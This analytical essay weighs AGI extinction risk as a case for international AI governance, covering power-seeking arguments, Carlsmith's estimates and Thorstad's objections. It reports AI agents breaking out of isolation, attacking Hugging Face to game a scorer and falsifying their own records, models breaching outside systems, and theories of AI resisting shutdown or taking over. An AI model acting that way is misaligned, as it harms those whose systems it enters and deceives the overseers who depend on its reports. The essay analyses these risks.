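# Extinction risk from AGI as a reason for global AI governance, and the scientific disagreement about it

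## What the argument says and what its terms mean

The claim that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and that governments should therefore act on it together, reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other society-wide dangers. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by that day, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

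Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, headed the list. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, although their own companies were racing to build the technology. Other signatories included the climate scientist Alan Robock, the former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs Angela Kane, and professors at Chinese universities. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that no leader of Meta had. The list is good evidence that concern about extinction had spread well beyond a fringe, but poor evidence about the size of the risk, because people who put the chance at one in a thousand and people who put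 it at one in two could both sign sincerely.

The sentence contains a priority but no policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the drafters had not specified what the dangers were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do so. The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message", and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the dangers and the remedies. Some signatories did have remedies in mind. Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported government licences for makers of the largest models and, with two colleagues, had proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The statement includes neither proposal, and "global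 priority" does not imply either of them, since pandemics and nuclear war are both global priorities and states deal with them through very different institutions.

In the press release, Hendrycks went further than the sentence his colleagues had signed, saying that reducing the risk "will require global action". It takes an argument to get from the claim that reducing the risk is a priority to the claim that it requires global action, and a reader can accept some parts of that argument while rejecting others.

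### The terms

The statement refers to AI, but most versions of the argument concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from human psychology in ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Physical skill and economic value do not count towards the score. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead define a series of levels, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises. At the "competent" level, a general system matches the median skilled adult across most tasks. Higher levels require the 90th and then the 99th percentile, and a "superhuman" system outperforms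 everyone. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered testing whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Superintelligence, which lies beyond most of these thresholds, is AI much more capable than humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

The argument depends on how AGI is defined. A machine that matches one well-educated adult is not obviously more dangerous than that adult. Anyone who thinks that AGI could kill everybody must therefore be making a further assumption, perhaps that such systems would run in enormous numbers, or that they would take over AI research and produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "recursive AI", for systems that could do all AI research without people, and they do not include that ability in their definition of AGI. They also point out that some dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, including systems able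 to engineer pandemic pathogens or run cyber campaigns against power grids. In that case, an international rule that took effect only at AGI would come too late for those dangers, and a sceptic who shows that AGI is far off has not answered the worry about pathogens. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also raises the practical difficulty that policymakers will find it hard to write effective rules while researchers lack an empirically grounded measure of progress.

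Extinction means the death of all human beings. The philosopher Greaves (2023) points out two complications in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. Second, if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced humans, the change need not be a catastrophe from a standpoint that is impartial between species. This second complication matters little for asteroids, but it matters for AI because the machines themselves might be the successors. The argument for governance uses the plain meaning, in which everybody dies, and few governments are impartial between their citizens and possible successors.

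An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as lasting loss of control over its own future. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk* (2013) is the usual reference for it. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm to human well-being, from which humanity may be able to recover.

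A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would be a global catastrophe. It would not be extinction, because nine in ten people would survive, and if their societies recovered, it would not be an existential catastrophe either. In his earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called disasters of this sort "endurable" and contrasted them with "terminal" ones, which annihilate their victims or cripple them irreversibly. If the survivors fell back to subsistence and advanced civilisation never re-emerged, Greaves would class the pandemic as an existential catastrophe.

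If machines ruled permanently but everyone stayed alive, humanity would not be extinct, and its population might even be growing. This would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because people would have lost for good the power to decide what happens to them. Whether it would also be a catastrophe for human well-being depends on how the machines treated people, and a comfortable captivity would be hard to classify. Greaves notes a further difficulty, using the example of a worldwide dictatorship that comes to power with the help of AI. Someone living shortly after the takeover could predict that it would be permanent but could not know it.

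Writers on the subject use its terms inconsistently. In 2022, Congress limited "existential risk" to human extinction and defined "global catastrophic risk" separately, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Permanent rule by machines is therefore an existential risk under Bostrom's definition but not under the U.S. Code. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) shifts between different outcomes within a single paragraph. It cites a survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, which could leave billions of survivors, and in the next sentence gives odds of 10% or more for a "species-ending" catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments, is more careful about likelihoods but also groups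 different outcomes together. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it mentions the marginalisation and extinction of humanity together as the worst results that some experts take seriously.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) uses "global governance" for all regulatory processes beyond the nation-state, including regional ones, and counts companies and campaign groups among the participants. In the argument from extinction, the term has a narrower meaning. It covers the rules, standards and institutions that states agree on among themselves, from a shared scientific assessment to a binding treaty. This excludes voluntary pledges by companies, which may be useful but are not what people have in mind when they compare AI with nuclear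 weapons.

### The four premises

With the terms in place, the argument looks like this:

1. AGI has a non-negligible probability of causing extinction or a global catastrophe.
2. A probability of that size warrants costly prevention.
3. States and companies acting alone cannot provide that prevention.
4. Feasible international measures would lower the risk by enough to outweigh the harm they do.

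If all four claims are true, states have good reason to adopt the measures. Published versions of the argument tend to focus on one claim and cover the others only briefly.

The opening premise is easier to accept than a claim about extinction alone, because it says extinction "or" global catastrophe. Almost everyone would consider a global catastrophe more probable, since it takes much less to cause one. But someone who defends the premise by pointing to catastrophes that humanity would survive can't then justify prevention by how bad it would be to lose everyone. The premise also leaves open a date and a condition. "A 5% chance of extinction by 2100" and "a 5% chance of extinction if somebody builds AGI" are different claims, and only the second is compatible with thinking that nobody will build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records disagreement about whether the probability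 is negligible. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it could be.

Druzin and colleagues offer the fullest defence of the claim that an uncertain probability of extinction can create a duty to act. They concede that scientists have no consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and that most of the experts who warn of it do not claim the probability is high. They then appeal to the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing preventive measures when delay could bring irreversible harm. In their view this is a general principle of international law, and together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate AI. They acknowledge that lawyers dispute the principle's exact content. A more serious problem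 for the argument is that a duty not to wait for certainty does not determine how much a government should spend, or how much of the benefit of AI it should give up.

Philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. On a view that adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, the loss of all future generations is far worse than the deaths of those alive now. Greaves observes that this conclusion is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which judge how bad an outcome is by how bad it is for particular people. Greaves also notes that some philosophers think an early end to humanity would on balance be good because of what humans do to other animals. The premise about costly prevention does not depend on the value of future generations if eight billion deaths are enough to justify the cost, but how high a cost is acceptable may well depend on it.

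*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists three reasons researchers give for thinking that domestic rules are inadequate. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation between states. The harms cross borders. Without an agreement, states that compete with one another may neglect safety. These are reasons to want joint action, but the argument also needs the premise that joint action would work, which is arguably the premise that advocates defend least.

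That last premise depends on the share of the risk that a measure would remove. Suppose the risk is 10% and a treaty removes a hundredth of it. The risk then falls by 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 1% and a treaty removes half of it, the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which is five times as much. So someone who thinks the risk is low but has some confidence in diplomacy can have a better case for a treaty than someone who thinks the risk is high but expects every treaty to fail. The harms to weigh against this reduction include any delayed medicine, lost growth or power handed to the wrong institution. The comparison should also include alternatives, since a treaty that is better than doing nothing might still be worse than spending the same effort on technical safety research.

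### Four levels of measures

"International measures" range from a committee of scientists to a ban, and few people support or oppose all of them. A simplified scale has four levels: shared science and incident reporting, common testing standards, licensing with international verification, and a prohibition on superintelligence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions an earlier catalogue, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, of seven models for international AI institutions.

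In the least demanding proposals, governments would share what they know. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts would assess the capabilities of advanced systems and ways of managing them. Incident reporting, which would let countries learn from each other's accidents, also belongs in this group. These measures don't require anyone to slow down. The case for them requires only a weak version of the first premise, because a body of this kind is worth having even if the risk is merely uncertain, and it would be best placed to find out if there were no danger.

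Common testing standards would require more from states, which would have to agree on how to examine a model for dangerous abilities and accept, or at least understand, each other's results. The tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is safe, and they note that small changes in a test's wording can considerably alter a model's performance. A bad standard might do harm by giving false assurance.

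Licensing would require developers to get permission before building the most powerful systems, and verification would let states check that others were enforcing the rule. Most proposals would apply to systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty of this type, in which a network of national institutes would audit models above a threshold and could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable. Such a regime costs money, delays products and admits foreign inspectors to commercially and militarily sensitive places, so states will want more than a bare possibility of disaster before they agree to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that one standing objection to an "IAEA for AI" is the lack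 of agreement on how risky frontier AI is.

The strictest proposals are for prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures. Some draft treaties, which a later section examines, set a numerical limit. One by Tolga Bilge would forbid any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the European Union's AI Act only places additional duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

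Each step up the scale generally imposes greater burdens and rules out more, so it needs stronger premises. Someone proposing a prohibition would have to show that the danger is grave, that testing and licensing would not contain it, that states could detect a secret project, and that the benefits of superintelligence are worth giving up for as long as the ban lasts. The ordering has exceptions. A flat ban on very large training runs might be easier to police than a licensing system that relies on many expert judgements, and a person who thinks that no test can establish safety may support a ban but regard licensing as worse than useless. It is also not always prudent to start with the weakest measures and wait for evidence, because the first clear evidence of danger might be the catastrophe itself.

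### Sufficient and necessary reasons

If the four premises hold for a measure such as licensing, extinction risk is a sufficient reason for it, and nothing else about AI needs to be true for licensing to be justified. Extinction risk may not be a necessary reason, because licensing could have another justification. Proving that there is no extinction risk would therefore not prove that licensing is unjustified.

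Governments can have reasons for international AI rules other than extinction risk, although some sceptics write as though refuting the extinction claim removed the case for any such rules. Tallberg and colleagues explain the growth of these rules by two features of AI unrelated to extinction. First, its effects cross borders. States that regulate lightly may gain an advantage in, for example, autonomous weapons, which gives each state a motive to regulate less than its rivals. Second, the multinational companies that develop AI can operate in many jurisdictions at once. Druzin and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, do not confront the risk of extinction. If they are right, governments have already made rules across borders for other reasons.

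How much the case for governance depends on extinction risk may also differ by level. The case for a shared scientific body hardly depends on it. The danger of engineered pandemics or attacks on power grids might be enough to justify licensing. The case for prohibiting superintelligence depends on extinction risk much more, but not entirely, because someone who thinks humanity would survive could still want to forbid a technology that might permanently take control from humans.

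Reasons can also combine to justify a measure. Suppose the dangers of cyberattack and engineered disease justify most of the cost of licensing, and a small probability of extinction justifies the rest. Extinction risk is then necessary to the case for licensing but not sufficient. It is necessary only because the other two dangers do not justify the full cost, and if the expected harm from cyberattacks were sufficiently greater, licensing would be justified without it.

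## How AGI might cause extinction or a global catastrophe

The case for governance starts from the claim that AGI has a non-negligible probability of causing extinction or a global catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to estimate that probability, so people instead describe how a disaster might unfold and ask whether each step is possible and how likely it is. Most accounts follow one of three routes. An AI system might seek power against the wishes of its makers, people might use AI to do harm on a vast scale, or people might gradually lose influence as machines take over the work that companies and governments need them to do.

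### Three routes

The power-seeking route begins in training, where developers reward a modern AI system for good results over many trials rather than writing its goals line by line. The tendencies that emerge can differ from the ones the developers wanted, which is called misalignment. (A "goal" in this literature is whatever a system's behaviour steadily works towards, and does not imply feelings.) Suppose a misaligned system can plan months ahead and predict that people may retrain it or switch it off. Almost any plan it makes will go better if it keeps running, controls money and computing power, and avoids correction. This is why the instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share intermediate ones. Such a system would do best by behaving well during testing and acting only once it had enough access to succeed. People might then die because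 they were an obstacle, or because the system used the land, energy and air they depend on for something else.

*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, is among the bleakest versions of this account. MIRI writes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Much of its case consists of reasons to expect AI systems far more capable than people. MIRI argues that human level is not a natural stopping point, since programs for the board game Go went within a year from never beating a professional in a match to never losing to the best. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI that was good at AI research could speed up its own improvement. These reasons leave open what such systems would aim at. For that, MIRI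 relies on two further claims, which are the subject of most of the dispute: that a superintelligence would pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.

People could also cause a catastrophe with a perfectly obedient AI. Someone who wants to start a deadly epidemic has to learn how, obtain materials, make the pathogen work and release it without being caught first, and the attempt fails if any one step fails. In the 1990s, lack of skill stopped the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo from producing a working biological weapon, even though it had money and trained scientists. An AI that could tutor novices and find the errors in their work would make skill less of an obstacle, so more people could attempt an attack. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of the American research organisation RAND said that AI's abilities in biology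 were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

A model's score on a biology test does not by itself give the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to attack and how often they fail for other reasons. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate that probability using historical cases, expert judgement and base rates. In its fairly modest central scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. An epidemic caused by such an attack could kill people on a global scale, and the scenario does not require AGI.

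The last route is a gradual loss of human influence, without an AI takeover or an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A firm or state that holds back falls behind its competitors, so each step makes sense to whoever takes it. The effects also reinforce one another. A government that draws its revenue from automated industry depends less on its citizens' goodwill, and the owners of that industry have more money to influence the law. Eventually, people may be unable to reverse the process or even secure what they need to live.

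The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligence causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and economic disruption weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also accumulative, but it doesn't require a collapse, because people could lose control of the economy while it was booming. Both accounts are weakened by their timescale, since over years or decades voters and governments could notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the capacity to respond also erodes, which is plausible late in the process but less so early on.

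### What it would take to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, considers only extinction, not mass death or collapse. Michael Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to refute it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

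The team concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, because there are too few weapons to irradiate all usable farmland and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Pathogens seemed a more plausible cause, though a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases could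 make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep operating after the society that maintained it had collapsed. His team judged that an attempt lacking any of the four would fail, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. They also thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

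Misuse is mainly a route to global catastrophe rather than extinction. Human attackers with an obedient AI could kill a large part of humanity, but few people want everyone dead, themselves included, and those who do could hardly keep hunting survivors after their own supplies and helpers were gone. Gradual loss of human influence leads first to an existential catastrophe that people survive. A power-seeking AI system is the most direct route to extinction because only it could combine motive, means and independence from human support, though it might also take control and leave people alive.

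RAND's view that an AI would need to aim at human extinction to cause it is open to doubt. Humans have unintentionally wiped out many species by taking over their habitats, and a machine economy that altered the atmosphere for its own purposes could do the same to people. Vermeer's team studied campaigns of killing, so they did not really test that possibility. They also examined only known threats, whereas people who fear superintelligence expect it to find new ones. That may be right, but claims about undiscovered weapons are very hard to test.

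### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the power-seeking route into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the rows above are true | Running product |
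|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
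| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not include new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith's 5% is a probability of existential catastrophe, which people might survive, so his probability of extinction can be no higher. The 5% also reflects his doubts about whether anyone would build such systems by 2070. Someone who is certain that the systems will exist by then and that companies will want them, but who accepts his estimates about alignment and control, would set the first two rows to 100% and get 9.9%, which is close to his revised figure.

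Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can also mislead. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and six at 50% give less than 2%, so a cautious person who moves every estimate towards 50% will get a low total without having considered whether it should be low. The list of premises also leaves out misuse and gradual disempowerment. Its main merit is that two people with very different totals can find the premise they disagree about.

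### Thorstad's objections

For many philosophers, the disagreement begins with the claims that alignment is difficult and that misaligned systems will seek power. Both claims rely on instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of this thesis have established a weak version of it but used a much stronger one.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. "Goal Realization" holds that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" holds that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which holds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with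 it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once, so an agent can want power without sacrificing its other goals to get it. Thorstad also mentions, but does not pursue, a doubt about whether AI systems maximise goals at all.

The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems would seize power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values some other goal so highly that it outweighs that harm.

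Advocates describe three ways this might happen. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent meant to keep tomatoes watered put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. A system may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Developers may also fail to detect a bad goal, especially if the system has reason to hide it. Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree. But the examples come mostly from very simple systems, and he thinks broader training narrows the range of such errors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, and it refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

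Because the informal argument has left many people unconvinced, some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

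Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward, so power measures only the ability to shape the future, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

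Turner and colleagues prove that, for "most" rewards, a state from which the agent can reach more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer. "Most" here means that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favour the state with more options as favour the other. Shutdown can be represented as a state that the agent can never leave. In a simplified case, an agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the ten rewards all differ. A random shuffle puts the highest reward on shutdown one time in ten, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in the other nine.

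Thorstad's first objection is that the proof suggests only that an agent would resist shutdown. This answers people who say they could just switch off an agent that was trying to disempower humanity, but it gives no reason to think that an agent would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. But Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. "Power" in the formula means being in a good position to achieve a goal, such as saving the whales, rather than having power over anyone.

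Thorstad next objects that the danger looks easy to fix. Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. Either engineers can make AI safe this way, or a sophisticated agent would realise that all those states are much the same as being off. Thorstad has sympathy for the second answer, but anyone who gives it is no longer counting states, which is all the theorem does.

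Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that shuffled rewards have no influence on a real agent. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Pointing out that he could also blackmail or murder her increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. His values came from his upbringing, and an AI's values come from training that people select, however imperfectly. The theorem doesn't model training, so it is a poor guide to what training will produce.

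He draws a wider lesson from Gallow, that any argument for dangerous power-seeking needs more than minimal assumptions about what an agent is like. Another philosopher, Adam Bales, distinguishes several senses of "disempowerment", many of which fall well short of catastrophe. Thorstad concludes that governments' level of concern calls for an equally strong argument, and that the leading versions of the power-seeking argument are not strong enough.

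### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's criticism of the theorem seems right as Turner and colleagues stated it. Krakovna and Kramár tried to repair the theorem in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They counted only the goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, and proved under simplifying assumptions that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers the complaint that the theorem leaves out training. But it still treats the compatible goals as open possibilities, whereas Thorstad would say that a model trained on a vast record of human moral discussion is much more likely to learn some of them than others.

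Advocates have a stronger reply, which is that the argument only requires some AI systems to seek power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns "a wide range" of agents. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems seek power, and many copies of one family of models might be enough. Precautions can be justified even if most systems are safe, just as banks have vaults even though most people don't rob them. But if only a few systems are dangerous, the others may help people contain them, which makes full disempowerment less likely.

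The bank analogy is also incomplete. A person who doesn't rob a bank has scruples, but can also be arrested and has no prospect of ruling the world. Human restraint has developed among rough equals. Nobody has observed an agent that could take over at little risk to itself, so ordinary human behaviour is weak evidence about what such an agent would do.

The most contestable step in Thorstad's case is inferring how a model would behave from GPT-4o's answer. A model's ability to explain why a plan is wrong does not establish that it would avoid such a plan in the middle of a long task, with a reward at stake. There was evidence on that question in 2026.

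### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts.

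About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A fault in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They divided the work, with one agent sending out hundreds of assignments, and some risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the automated scorer worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still took part. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified its own record, always on a small scale.

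Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The rate was much higher when the UK AI Security Institute tested one model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The two rates are hardly comparable, because most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack anything, while the British testers had given Mythos 5 a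 hacking task with internet access and the usual safeguards off.

These incidents weaken Thorstad's inference from moral understanding to moral conduct, because the agents produced text that identified what they were not supposed to do and then did it. The incidents give much less support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents at OpenAI sought access to other systems in order to get a passing score, which is a mild form of instrumental convergence. Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt to gain lasting control over people.

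### Three alleged fallacies

Some critics think the whole idea of AGI is confused. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025) that it rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can be general or unlimited, that machines will have goals and a drive for self-preservation as humans do, and that superior intelligence brings unlimited power over the physical and social world.

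Mueller is right that no machine can do everything, and the variety of definitions of AGI gives some support to his complaint that the concept is vague. But the argument for risk requires only that an AI have a wide enough range of abilities to be dangerous. The agents in the July incident, which ran on several models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, planned, delegated, wrote software, researched the scoring system and tampered with evidence. No one had put this combination of tasks together for them.

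Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) support the charge of anthropomorphism in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They hold that the system did not fail, because agents given a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate options will take harmful shortcuts. They also warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as a report of its motives, since it is only plausible text given the training data and the context. That caution is fair for phrases such as "the agents recognised", but it does not apply to the record of what the agents did. Their explanation is also not reassuring, because people who fear power-seeking AI agree that harmful shortcuts follow logically from a fixed goal. That argument does not require a machine with human feelings or an instinct to survive.

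Mueller's objection about power holds up best after the events of 2026. Intelligence does not supply electricity, factories or physical labor, and RAND makes a similar point with its requirements that an AI control physical systems and outlast its human helpers. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended. Still, an AI would not need unlimited power to cause a catastrophe, and it could persuade or pay people to do physical work for it. The objection shows that advocates have to explain how a system would get from breaking into computers to controlling the things that keep people alive, and many accounts cover that step only briefly.

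### How much control there is now

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, devoted its first thematic brief to the July incident. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for loss of control that researchers had long warned about: a system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to do so. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel defines loss of control as people having no reliable way to steer, limit or halt a system that acts on its own. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of these agents for some days, and the activity then stopped.

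The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, according to the panel's summary. The panel adds that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. Both points are correct, but they do little to reduce uncertainty about the probability of extinction.

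Tucker and colleagues object that the panel treats corporate negligence as a technical mystery. They argue that the company's legal liability is already sufficient grounds for action, without a contested story about catastrophe. The two sides partly agree, since the panel itself says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. A company can be negligent about the environment in which its agents run and also be training agents that break rules. The two sides disagree about more capable systems. If the company's security were the only problem, better security would fix it. But the panel fears that agents may come to understand the safeguards and plan around them, and the falsified records are an early and rather clumsy example.

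The July agents fell far short of an extinction threat by the criteria on RAND's list. They showed no sign of aiming to kill anyone, controlled no weapons or factories, and could not have kept themselves running. They did show some ability to hide their actions. In Carlsmith's framework, the incident is a reason to raise the probability that some misaligned systems will seek power, although the damage was far below his trillion-dollar threshold for "high-impact". It provides little evidence about whether such a problem would grow until all of humanity was disempowered, which was one of the two premises he doubted most.

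In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models at the time were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because they probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and partly because severe hidden misalignment was improbable. If a model did have pervasive hidden misalignment, the company rated mitigation of the catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely".

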